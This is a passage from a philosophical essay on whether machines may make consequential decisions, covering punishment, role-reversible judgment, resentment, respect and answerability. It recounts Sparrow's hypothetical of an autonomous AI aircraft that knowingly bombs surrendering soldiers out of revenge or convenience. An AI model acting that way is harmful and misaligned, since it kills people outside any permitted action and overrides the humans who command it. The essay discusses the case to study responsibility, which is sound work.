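Tasioulas and Ebrahimi Afrouzi would have to rank the machine's own reasons last. They think no machine of the kind they discuss could decide on such reasons or stand behind them, and in this version no human does so either. But the premise requires only that the decider can give reasons and defend them, so a machine that really could do both would satisfy it and would rank above the agency's answer. Pasquale would still object, because he thinks a human being should think about the claimant's case, however well a machine reasons.

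## The view that whoever decides must be open to sanction

One could also complete the IBM slide's argument by saying that a decider must have something to lose. If the official refused the claimant because he couldn't be bothered to read her file, his superior could discipline him, a tribunal could criticise him, and she could tell him to his face what she thought of him, none of which would matter to a machine.

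People who hold this view disagree about what a decider must be exposed to. It might be punishment for the decision, the same kind of judgment that the decider passes on others, or the anger of the person harmed. A decider can be exposed to one of these without another. For example, a juror lives under the criminal law that she applies to the defendant, but nobody punishes her for a wrong verdict.

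### Someone to punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It understands the situation and has reasons for the bombing, perhaps the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed, but none that could justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

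The programmers would be at fault if they had been careless. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns may act more on its experience than on its programming. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Punishing the commanding officer seems more reasonable, but it becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses for itself. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is responsible if they do. An autonomous weapon, however, chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders only influence that choice.

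That leaves the machine. Sparrow holds that a responsible agent can fittingly be praised or blamed, and therefore rewarded or punished, so we must be able to imagine punishing it. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. He doubts that any of this would be punishment, because he assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people take seriously. If we punished a robot and then found that another one had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first robot and owed it compensation. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard, though he doesn't try to prove it. He adds that a machine that did meet it would defeat the purpose of building it, since its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls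 the difficulty of punishing a machine the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how a machine could be independent enough to excuse its commander and yet not be responsible itself. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but he doesn't understand their moral significance well enough to deserve punishment for them.

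Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can be responsible for each death. He thinks this is the least respect we can show an enemy, and that without it we treat enemies like vermin. His practical reason is that nobody could prosecute war crimes if nobody were responsible for them. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave a death with no one to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result, among which he counts anti-personnel mines. Deploying the robot therefore wrongs its victims if nobody takes the blame, or the officer if she has to take it.

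Sparrow requires *someone* to be responsible for every decision, but not necessarily the decider. His argument combines this milder principle with the claim that a responsibility gap exists, so it would lose its force if some person could fairly take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of a high office, even if nothing else connects her to what the machine later does. This justifies the arrangement better to the officer, who has consented, than to the dead soldiers' families. They would have a volunteer to blame, but she might know nothing about why the machine attacked.

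Sparrow himself says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. But giving them that account doesn't require anyone to suffer. He could reply that accepting responsibility for killing someone partly means accepting that one may be punished for it. This is plausible for killing but much less so for a benefit refusal. If an official misreads an ambiguous medical report, the claimant can reasonably expect him to correct the mistake and apologise, but few people would think it disrespectful to her if nobody punished him.

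(Sparrow's later case against autonomous weapons, according to *Robots and Respect* (2016), relies on the claim that they fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. The reply there is that many accepted weapons do no better.)

Sparrow is also doubtful about putting a human in the loop. Requiring an operator to approve every lethal attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Even where a person makes the final decision, the problem can return in another form. Sparrow describes research on systems that turn a fighter pilot's radar data into moving icons, each marked as a probable friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether he is responsible for the death. He is in much the same position as the official who signs a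 recommendation, but has only seconds to decide.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

The usual defence of human decision-makers is that they catch disastrous errors that machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect this defence to weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that would hold even if machines became better judges than humans.

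They find it in democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be susceptible to such decisions, and that the judge and the judged should, in a meaningful sense, be able to change places. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who thinks that she might have been the defendant judges him as one citizen judges another, and the verdict becomes part of a community's self-government. Their main case is the criminal jury, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. They don't claim that anyone invented juries for the sake of role-reversibility, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep juries.

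Juries are a problem for the view that deciders must defend their reasons, since jurors give none, but they fit role-reversibility easily. A juror at a burglary trial doesn't have to explain her verdict to anybody, but she is subject to the same burglary law as the defendant. Role-reversibility isn't a form of accountability in Bovens's sense, because it requires only that the decider be liable to the same treatment as the person before her, not that she answer to a forum or face consequences for deciding badly.

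The strength of this argument depends on how likely the reversal has to be. An official who assesses disability claims may well become disabled. An immigration officer who is a citizen by birth runs almost no risk of being deported by her own country, and a family court judge will never again be a child whose home a court must decide. Many human deciders therefore fail the test if "meaningful" requires a real prospect of changing places. Most would pass if a remote possibility were enough, but it is hard to see how the thought of it would restrain anyone. Criminal law avoids most of this difficulty because it applies to nearly everybody, though a rich juror still has little reason to fear a charge of stealing food. The argument is therefore strongest for juries and much weaker for the management decisions on the slide.

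Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a different objection. He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary while humans do the judging, but regards it as a formal ideal serving substantive ends that AI judges might achieve without it. Suppose one of those ends is to stop judges from treating others more harshly than they would want to be treated themselves. Human judges have interests of their own and belong to a class and a neighbourhood, so it is useful to bind them by the law they apply. A machine has no neighbourhood to favour, and though it may have absorbed prejudices from its training data, the threat of prosecution wouldn't remove them, while testing might. He concludes more generally that a new technology may separate a form from the purpose it has served for centuries. He still rejects AI judges, on the separate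 ground that they have no rationale for their verdicts.

To resist this objection, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need an end that only a vulnerable judge can serve. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they say that this end is mercy. They argue that people who could be in the defendant's place are more willing to show mercy, that a humane legal system depends on it, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, says that justice gives people what they deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved by definition and legal rules cannot fully explain it. The lecture concludes only that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, which leaves open the possibility that someone could automate it.

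This is partly right. Engineers could program a machine to reduce every hundredth sentence, but a defendant who benefited would have been lucky. They could also program it to reduce sentences where human judges usually have, but then the defendant would have met the conditions of a rule. Nobody would have decided to spare him in either case. If mercy means that someone entitled to impose a penalty chooses not to, it requires someone who can make that choice.

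But the judge need not be the one who decides whether to show mercy. Many countries give a president or monarch the power to pardon, so a legal system could in principle let machines pass sentence and leave mercy to a human office. The person in that office may be among the people in the country least likely to be put on trial, which suggests that mercy doesn't depend very closely on role-reversal. Role-reversal can also make mercy uneven. The thought "that could have been me" comes most easily about people who resemble us, and a juror who feels it for a student caught with drugs may not feel it for a homeless man caught with the same drugs. There is also less room for mercy in the benefit office. An official who grants a benefit out of pity to someone who doesn't qualify departs from the published rules that other claimants have to follow.

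### Resentment and its targets

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson offered another way to understand what people want from someone who has harmed them. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he started from how people respond to each other rather than from which powers a responsible person must have. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether she slipped or did it out of contempt, but you will resent it only if she did it out of contempt. People feel resentment at ill will or indifference towards themselves, indignation when it is directed at someone else, and guilt when they recognise it in their own conduct. Strawson called these responses, along with others such as gratitude and forgiveness, reactive attitudes.

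Resentment can lapse for different reasons. If someone who trod on your hand could not have seen it, she showed you no ill will, so you stop resenting the injury but still regard her as someone you could resent. With a small child or a person in the grip of a delusion, we may take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person instead of arguing with him. We can also take this attitude towards an ordinary adult, for relief from the strains of involvement. Strawson doubted that we could keep it up all the time, and thought that a life without resentment would also lack most friendship and love.

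The claimant may well be furious when a machine refuses her, but her anger at it is futile if it cannot bear her any ill will or feel the force of her complaint. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think this is the real problem with responsibility for AI.

Matthias had attributed the problem to missing knowledge and control. Vallor and Vierkant call these a red herring, because humans often lack them as well. Hunger, tiredness and unconscious stereotypes affect our choices, and we often make up an answer when someone asks why we did something. They also mention experiments in which people were influenced by cues they did not consciously notice. National flags moved votes towards more central parties, and words about helping others increased some people's donations. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute whether many such findings can be repeated, but their argument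 does not depend on the experiments. For example, a doctor who misses a diagnosis must still answer to the patient, even if she cannot say in hindsight why the symptoms suggested a different disease to her.

To explain how this can be fair, they draw on Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who see responsibility as a skill that people acquire and maintain with the help of others, more like being good at mountain biking than being lactose intolerant. Blame is one way people train each other. The patient's pain at the doctor's mistake may lead the doctor to check doubtful cases with a colleague from then on, even if she could not have avoided this mistake. But blame works only if she is vulnerable to it, as she is when she can feel ashamed and risks her reputation and livelihood.

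Now suppose the patient uploads his test results and an AI system produces the diagnosis. A medical professional checks samples of the system's output from time to time but never meets patients. The diagnosis is wrong, and the patient is left permanently disabled. The person who must face him might be the medical professional, a data scientist or whoever built the model. None of them accepted his trust, and perhaps none of them thinks it is their duty to answer him. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap. The patient is exposed to the system's power, but the system cannot feel his response, and the organisation shields the people around the system from that response.

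They then change one detail, making the medical professional the system's inventor, sole builder and sole deployer. She may have no better idea of why it gave this diagnosis than the evaluator did, yet it seems clear that she must answer to the patient. This is a persuasive case against treating knowledge and control as the whole problem. It also shows that the decider need not be the one who is vulnerable, since the machine still makes the diagnosis. The gap closes because the patient can turn to a particular person who is responsible for having the machine diagnose him. A large hospital could try to do the same by appointing a doctor to take on each patient the system diagnoses, provided she has the power to act on what he tells her.

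That proviso matters because being vulnerable is not enough either. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent faced with a stranded passenger. A decade ago she might have called an operations number and argued for him. Now she can look at a screen that shows what he already knows and point him to an app. She feels his anger but learns nothing from it, since she neither caused the problem nor can fix it, and both know it would be unfair to blame her. Vallor and Vierkant think the arrangement also harms her, because it prevents her from acting well when the situation calls for it.

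If the purpose of blame is to improve future conduct, however, the one who decides may not need to feel it. Engineers can correct a machine that makes mistakes, perhaps more reliably than a patient's distress corrects a doctor, who may react by ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding difficult patients. Dane Leigh Gogoshin has argued that reliably following moral norms could be enough for a machine to belong to the moral community. Vallor and Vierkant reply that responsibility practices aim to develop moral agents, who understand why the norms matter, and that a machine's good behaviour comes entirely from the understanding of the people who design, use and regulate it. They add that, besides encouraging compliance, moral exchanges between people who are vulnerable to each other help to form their characters and sustain trust between them.

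With this addition, their view no longer depends only on results, which makes it harder to refute but also harder to apply. Even before computers, most claimants never met the official who decided their case. Vallor and Vierkant recognise that large bureaucracies and corporations have long had the same gap, and they expect the solutions to be similar. They don't propose banning machines from making decisions, and they acknowledge that they have diagnosed the problem without fully solving it.

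### An inquiry that cannot punish

Each of these arguments assumes that a decider who has nothing to fear lacks something important. Political theorists have separately disputed whether a person can be accountable to a forum that cannot impose sanctions.

Andreas Schedler's *Conceptualizing Accountability* (1999) divides accountability into answerability, the obligation of officials to inform people about their conduct and explain it, and enforcement, the capacity to punish misconduct. In his view, exposing wrongdoing without any consequences for the wrongdoer is usually a diminished form of accountability. Mark Philp leaves sanctions out of the definition. In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (2009), he argues that an official is accountable for some matter when somebody can require her to report, explain and justify her conduct in it to them. A power to punish may make her more willing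 to comply, but it is a separate power, and the forum that hears her account need not have it.

Jane Mansbridge's *A Contingency Theory of Accountability* (2014) argues that the need for sanctions depends on circumstances. When people have good reason to distrust their officials, they need to monitor them and threaten sanctions. When officials already want what the public wants, it may be better to choose them carefully and expect them to explain themselves in an open exchange, because heavy monitoring costs money and can damage the motives that made them trustworthy. Mansbridge keeps sanctions in reserve for officials who betray that trust.

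Suppose the benefits agency has wrongly refused thousands of claims, and the government sets up a public inquiry. In the United Kingdom, the Inquiries Act 2005 lets the chair of an inquiry compel witnesses to give evidence, but the inquiry cannot determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. If the official spends a day explaining to the claimant's lawyer why he refused her claim, but faces no sanction, has anyone held him to account?

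Schedler could point out that sanctions are still present. A witness who ignores the summons without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and testifying badly on camera can end a career. However, the threat of prosecution only secures the official's attendance and evidence. An official who attended and admitted to unreasonably refusing a thousand claims would face no penalty under that offence for the refusals. Philp can accept a penalty for failing to explain, since his definition refers to someone who can *require* an explanation.

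Suppose that the official's career cannot suffer either, because he has retired, the inquiry sits in private, and its report will not name him. The claimant can still learn why he refused her, show him where he went wrong and hear him admit it. It would be strange to tell her that no accounting had taken place. But she has no reason to think that the next official will be more careful because of it. So Philp seems right about what giving an account requires, and Schedler seems right that a public needs something more if it wants to control its officials.

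An inquiry could question a machine even if the machine feared nothing. If its operators kept good records, it might be a better witness than the official, who has forgotten most of his cases. But its answers might not give the real reasons for its decision, and the power to punish it would do little to show whether they did. Mansbridge's alternative relies on officials who are committed to the purpose of their work, so anyone who agrees with Tasioulas that a machine cannot make commitments will have to rely on testing it instead.

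### What a sanction is for

Does a sanction need a decider that can suffer? That depends on what the sanction is supposed to do.

A sanction can deter only if its target can foresee it and would prefer to avoid it. A company can't feel pain, but the prospect of a large fine can change what it does because people inside it care about the money. Engineers could change a machine's behavior more directly by altering it than by trying to deter it. The people worth deterring are those who might buy an unreliable system or ignore its errors, and lawmakers can threaten them with penalties whether or not they make the individual decisions.

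Sanctions also express blame. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that this distinguishes a punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket. By reprimanding an official, an agency tells the claimant that what happened to her was wrong, and other people can understand this even if he ignores it. The agency could tell her the same thing in a public apology without reprimanding anyone. But if the reprimand is meant to make the official understand, he has to be capable of understanding it. On Strawson's account, someone who fully recognises that he has treated another person with contempt feels guilty, which is painful. If an official agreed with every word of the reprimand and felt no discomfort at all, we would suspect that he hadn't understood it. It is hard to say whether a person or a machine could understand blame without feeling any pain, and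 the answer determines whether an official must be capable of suffering for a sanction to serve this purpose.

The need for a decider that can suffer is clearest if sanctions are meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve. Retributivists hold that a person who culpably does wrong deserves to suffer or lose something for it, even if this deters or persuades nobody. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people look for somebody to punish when an agent causes harm, so they will want retribution as robots cause more of it. But the robots are not fit to be punished, and their makers will often have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher warns that the public may then find scapegoats or lose faith in the law. He also notes that people who would like the law to abandon retribution could see this as an opportunity.

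The retribution gap is narrower than the responsibility gap in general. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* draws on a survey in which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish a culpability gap from accountability gaps. The culpability gap concerns whether anyone can justly be blamed. Accountability gaps arise because people struggle to trace and explain what a complex system did. Better records and clearer explanations could reduce the accountability gaps and still leave nobody who could justly be punished.

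For most decisions, a decider that can't deserve punishment may be acceptable. An official who decides correctly, or who reads the file carefully and makes an honest mistake, doesn't deserve to suffer. Desert matters when the decider is malicious or grossly negligent. It would be odd for a claimant to want a human official because he, unlike a machine, could wrong her badly enough to deserve punishment. The retributive argument is much stronger in Sparrow's case, where the victims are dead and the killing was deliberate. Even there, it shows that something would be missing after an atrocity, but a weapon that made atrocities much rarer could still be the better choice for the people it endangers.

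### Exposure without power

In the benefit office, the demand for someone with something to lose is dangerously attractive because an official's signature on a recommendation appears to satisfy it so easily. The agency can discipline the official whenever a refusal he signed turns out to be wrong. But if he could not check the machine's proposal, he is like Sparrow's officer, open to punishment for choices he did not control. Like the airline agent, he also faces people's anger and can do little in response. He doesn't deserve to be punished, and punishing him won't deter the people who bought the system.

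The official's own decision is much better. He had the file and the power to grant the claim, so it is fair to discipline him if he was lazy, and the claimant's anger may make him read the next file properly. But he needs to be more exposed to sanction than many officials are. If the claimant knows him only by a reference number and his union contract makes discipline almost impossible, she gets a human decider who has very little to lose.

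When the machine settles the claim and the agency answers for it, the head of the agency can lose her job over the software she bought and the error rate she accepted. It can be fair to sanction her for these because she chose them, and the prospect may lead her to test the next system before installing it. She is further from the claimant than the official was. But if she can also reverse the refusal, or has given that power to someone who will meet the claimant, the complaint reaches a person who can be penalised over it and can act on it. The arguments from sanction then favour this arrangement over an official who signs what he cannot check, even though a machine makes every decision.

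## The view that a human decision matters as a form of respect

People usually demand reasons, or someone to punish, because they think a decision was wrong. Suppose instead that a court gives a man a life sentence that a machine chose, every expert agrees with it, and he never appeals. Has anyone wronged him?

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka considers high-stakes decisions that doctors, judges and citizens make about people to whom they already have duties. She argues that leaving these decisions to a machine would degrade both the people it decided about and the people who handed the decisions over, even if the machine always reached the same conclusions as human experts.

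### A correct sentence that nobody endorses

A judge who reads out a sentence chosen by a machine is only reporting a result. Susienka thinks a moral agent must adopt the judgment and endorse it for the particular defendant, aware of what it will mean for his life. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. It involves feeling as well as thought, because a decision that changes someone's life "ought not leave us cold", even when it is right.

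She bases this duty on recognition respect, a term from Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). Darwall wanted to explain how everyone can deserve equal respect when we respect some people more than others. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or abilities, and people deserve different amounts of it. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some feature of a thing its proper weight when we decide what to do, and to act accordingly. We can have it for a law or for somebody's feelings. When we have it for a person, the feature that counts is that she is a person. So a judge may think very badly of a murderer and still owe him the same recognition respect as anyone else. The judge would fail to show it if she added five years to his sentence to please a newspaper.

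Strangers owe each other recognition respect too, but they don't owe each other diagnoses or verdicts. Doctors have duties of care to their own patients, and judges have duties of justice and respect to the defendants in their courtrooms. This is why Susienka doesn't call the problem a responsibility gap. Discussions of responsibility gaps are mostly about who should take the blame for a bad outcome. In the life sentence case, the outcome is correct and everyone knows it was the judge's job to decide, but the judge hasn't done it.

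The argument from roles fits doctors better than it fits some of her other examples. She says a patient denied coverage for a life-saving treatment also deserves a decision from someone who appreciates the stakes. But a claims assessor who has never met the patient has a much weaker relationship with him than his doctor does, and the same is true of the official who refuses the woman's disability benefit.

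A court might reply that it treats all defendants as equals by giving them the same unbiased machine. Susienka answers that the machine would treat them all alike, but no judge would recognise any of them as an equal. She also complains that a machine would judge her by her postcode and by statistics about people like her. This complaint is less convincing, because a human doctor also relies on statistics when she recommends chemotherapy that has helped most similar patients. Susienka goes too far when she says that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. A patient facing an operation needs to know that nine in ten people survive it. The complaint about statistics is fairer against a machine that uses only a few facts about a person and cannot account for the one that makes their case unusual.

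Susienka doesn't think a machine could bear the weight, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and doesn't share the vulnerability that makes people capable of compassion for each other. She adds that even if a machine could, we would still need to ask whether we should pass our duties to something that isn't part of our relationships.

### Why Adam cannot leave it to an app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, gives a reason why someone cannot simply hand off a moral decision. He imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam installs an app that predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily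 that night.

Most readers will think that Adam has behaved badly, even if the app was right. Yet nobody would criticise a man who used an app to work out his mortgage payments, or who let a reliable garage diagnose his car. If the garage made a mistake, he could console himself that he had chosen sensibly. Adam has no such consolation, because any remorse he comes to feel will be about *his* decision. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. Anyone with the right skills can solve an engineering problem for someone else, but people have to resolve their own moral dilemmas.

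Adam could still ask for advice. Its value would depend partly on who gave it, because someone who has faced a similar choice can stand behind her words in a way that shows she understands what is at stake. Sparrow points out that the same sentiment can be profound from a morally exemplary person and banal on a tea towel. He thinks a machine's advice can have no more authority than a book's, because a machine has not lived a life that could give its words weight and has no face to show whether it is sincere.

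The story is persuasive about Adam, but less so about machines. Much of Adam's fault lies in his failure to think, since he would have been almost as shallow if he had done whatever the hospital chaplain told him and gone to bed. The story is also about what Adam should do, whereas Susienka's argument requires that the person affected by the decision have a complaint, and it isn't obvious that Zack has one. Zack spent his career as a philosopher arguing that people should do whatever is best for the greatest number, and he might have trusted the app more than a grieving son.

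Many official decisions also look more like the mortgage than like Adam's choice. Anyone with the records can determine for anyone else whether a claimant has lived in the country for two years. An official's problem becomes more like Adam's when two medical reports conflict and he has to decide how much of the risk of error the claimant should bear.

### What judge and judged share

Tasioulas thinks that under the rule of law, the person being judged can receive a kind of reciprocity as well as explanation and answerability. He begins his chapter with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor hurries from one slave to the next, prescribing by trial and error without explaining anything. The free doctor questions his patient, learns from him, and prescribes only after persuading him to consent.

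In law, an official committed to applying the published rules reasons from the same standards that citizens use to plan what they do. Each exercises the capacity to act on reasons and recognises that capacity in the other. Tasioulas finds this reciprocity both between human beings and between members of one political community. A tourist on trial abroad, for example, has only the first kind of reciprocity with the judge.

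Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that a defendant would lose this reciprocity if a robot sentenced him, even if the robot were less biased than a human judge. He adds that machines don't share in human solidarity. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he lists reciprocity and solidarity separately from explanation and answerability, so he evidently doesn't think a machine could provide them just by explaining itself and answering for its decisions.

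Tasioulas and Susienka seem to disagree about medicine. He says that accuracy may be all-important in a cancer diagnosis, and that it largely doesn't matter whether a person or a machine provides it. She includes doctors among the people who should not hand over high-stakes decisions. But her argument applies much better to deciding whether to stop treatment than to reading a scan. A patient can reasonably want the most accurate reading, whether it comes from a person or a machine, and then want a doctor to decide with him what to do about it.

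### Before anyone asks

An official who signs a refusal without reading the file is still answerable for it, but he hasn't borne the weight of refusing the claimant. He would have had to bear it while deciding, whether or not she ever asked for his reasons.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to end life support for a man in a coma who has no family or friends, and nobody is likely to question her. She correctly decides to end it, but she does so between two phone calls, without it crossing her mind that a man is about to die. Something has gone wrong, and it is hard to describe it as a failure to answer to anyone. Cases like this probably support Susienka's view best.

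The view that a human decision matters as a form of respect has more difficulty with favourable decisions. If a machine grants a claimant her benefit, the decision may change her life as much as a refusal would, and no person has taken on the burden of making it, but it would be strange for her to feel degraded. A defender of the view could point to criminal trials, where an innocent defendant may want other people to recognise his innocence as well as release him. That seems right about acquittals, but with benefit claims a human decision seems to matter mainly to people who are refused.

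### The official who feels nothing

If an official with several files left near the end of the day refuses a claimant and feels nothing, does she get more recognition from him than she would from a machine?

Susienka would not defend the official. A human decision provides what she values only if the human takes it seriously, so her argument supports smaller caseloads as much as it supports a ban on machines. One might reply that the official could at least have recognised the claimant. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are not moral agents, and compares them with philosophers' zombies, which are physically identical to conscious people but experience nothing. The official is conscious and can recognise the claimant, but this makes matters worse in one respect, because he can also snub her and a machine cannot. If the machine's refusal involves disrespect, it comes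 from the people who decided that nobody would look at her file. Even they may have been taking claimants seriously, for example if they introduced the machine to end an eight-month wait.

It is also unclear how much the official has to feel. Someone who decides thirty claims a day could not agonise over each for long, and most patients would rather have a calm surgeon than a distressed one. Darwall's definition of recognition respect requires the decider to give a person's standing its proper weight in deliberation, and it doesn't mention distress. A calm official can give it that weight by reading the whole file and noticing that the claimant's case doesn't fit the usual pattern. This makes the demand on officials more reasonable, but it also makes it easier to imagine a machine meeting much of it.

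### People who would rather face a machine

The claimant may have to describe how she uses the toilet, and she might prefer to tell a machine because it will not think anything of her. Others have reason to fear the people who would judge them. Susienka accepts that someone from a group that courts have long treated unfairly might want an AI judge, and doesn't want to prevent it.

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) turn this kind of preference into a political argument that governments can promote freedom and equality by using automated systems to avoid human discretion. They draw on theories according to which it is wrong for people to dominate others or rank above them, and an official with discretion over someone's income can easily do both. Tasioulas can partly answer this, because he finds reciprocity only where officials are committed to the law, and an official who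 indulges his own prejudices is not. But a claimant cannot know in advance which kind of official will decide her case.

If others owe a person recognition, she should normally be able to waive it. The argument then supports a right to ask for a human decision more than a rule that imposes one on everyone. Susienka defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public deliberation to settle which cases those are.

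### What the people who hand over decisions lose

Susienka's second claim is that people who hand over such decisions degrade themselves, and a claimant's consent would not answer it. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that people flourish partly by having "effective responsibility" for their society. She fears that if machines make the serious decisions, citizens will stop exercising moral judgment and stop believing they have anything to contribute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the dignity of the judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) consider a related question about the dignity attached to socially important roles, including those of judges, teachers and medical professionals.

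A judge's dignity seems a poor reason to give a defendant a worse decision, since courts exist mainly for the people who come before them. Susienka draws a better argument from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society any statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to obey it. A judge who has to impose a cruel sentence herself may begin to doubt the law behind it. Susienka also mentions juries that acquit against the law and people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, an American law on the return of people who had escaped from slavery. A machine that applied such a law perfectly would leave fewer people in a position to refuse. But human judges did enforce that Act, so having to make a decision in person doesn't guarantee that a judge will doubt the law.

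Susienka is skeptical that having people approve the machine's proposals would solve both problems. She doubts that they would often overrule the machine, and worries that they would become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. Her account still allows an official to use a machine's recommendation, as long as he really makes the judgment his own.

### Is this only readiness to answer?

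An official who endorses a refusal thinks it justified, so he should be prepared to tell the claimant why. If he said that he had borne the full weight of refusing her but saw no reason to explain himself to her, we would doubt him. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, a later work by Darwall, supports this view by connecting respect for persons with the authority people have to make claims on each other. Whoever receives such a claim is answerable to the person who makes it, at least for considering it. If that is right, an official who respects the claimant already regards himself as answerable to her.

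But a person can be ready to answer for a decision without bearing its weight. An official might document every refusal so thoroughly that no tribunal could fault it, yet think of claimants only as possible appeals. Conversely, a juror may lie awake over a guilty verdict that she never has to explain to anyone, and the defendant had good reason to want jurors like her. So bearing the weight of a decision does seem to be a separate value from answerability, though in a conscientious official the two will usually go together.

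The respect shown by having a human decide matters most when the decision is grave and irreversible, as when a doctor ends life support. On its own, it matters much less in a benefit office, where a claimant would be wise to prefer an official who would reopen her file to one who was troubled by refusing her.

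## The view that someone else can answer for a machine's decision

A benefits agency that wants to use a machine might reply that the machine needn't answer for its decisions as long as a person does. The head of the agency could defend the machine's refusals, reverse the bad ones and apologise for them. People already answer for what others decided or did, and two of these arrangements are old enough to have well-developed rules.

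### Employers and ministers

If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while working, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer as well as the driver. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose, trained and supervised them with great care. Judges usually justify this on the grounds that the employer profits from the work, can insure against accidents and is well placed to prevent them.

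Vicarious liability fits machine decisions badly. It depends on somebody else's wrong, so a court has to find that the driver was negligent before it can make his employer pay. A machine cannot be negligent in law, so a victim normally has to show that the company was itself at fault or supplied a defective product. Vicarious liability also doesn't give the cyclist an explanation, since an insurer can pay her in full without anyone telling her why the driver didn't look.

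Ministers are a closer precedent. In the British system, a minister answers to parliament for her department, including decisions by officials she has never met. The classic case is Crichel Down, a stretch of Dorset farmland that the government bought compulsorily for a bombing range. Officials later refused to sell it back to the family that had owned part of it. An inquiry criticised the officials, and the agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned in 1954. In the parliamentary debate, the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, set out a minister's duties. A minister must defend officials who carried out her orders or her policy. If an official makes a minor mistake, she must accept responsibility and put it right. If an official does something reprehensible that she knew nothing about, she need not defend it, but she must still tell parliament what happened.

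This last duty is a useful model for machines because it rests on the minister's power over the department, not on any part she played in the act. But she can normally ask the official why he acted and pass on his answer. If nobody can find out why a machine made a decision, she can only report what it did and what she will change.

### Answerable without being at fault

Employers and ministers answer because a law or a convention requires it. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can be morally answerable for harm without any such rule, and without having done anything wrong. On his view, two conditions are together enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

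1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that kind.

He calls this strict moral answerability. "Strict" means that neither condition requires fault.

His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child. Kiener assumes that the driver took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the accident. But the driver did cause it, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, so he meets both conditions. The parents may demand that he explain what happened, describe the care he took and acknowledge his part in it. His answer can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from the driver even if the police have already told them.

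This differs from strict liability, under which a court can convict someone or make him pay however careful he was. The lorry driver can avoid blame by showing that he was careful, but he still has to answer. The view also differs from Shoemaker's, which ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment. On Shoemaker's view, this driver has nothing to answer for.

Kiener's argument for the view draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner. Suppose you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but don't take them. Gardner held that the reason remains, even if you were justified in staying at home, and becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener asks what the next best thing would be for the lorry driver. He argues that the driver must not dismiss the child's death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. That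 would show disrespect and add what philosophers call expressive harm, the harm of failing to respond properly to someone you have hurt. By answering, the driver accepts that the accident has connected him to the family and that they can make claims on him.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. Kiener (2025) develops the same case at book length as the "Lorry Driver Paradox", a set of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

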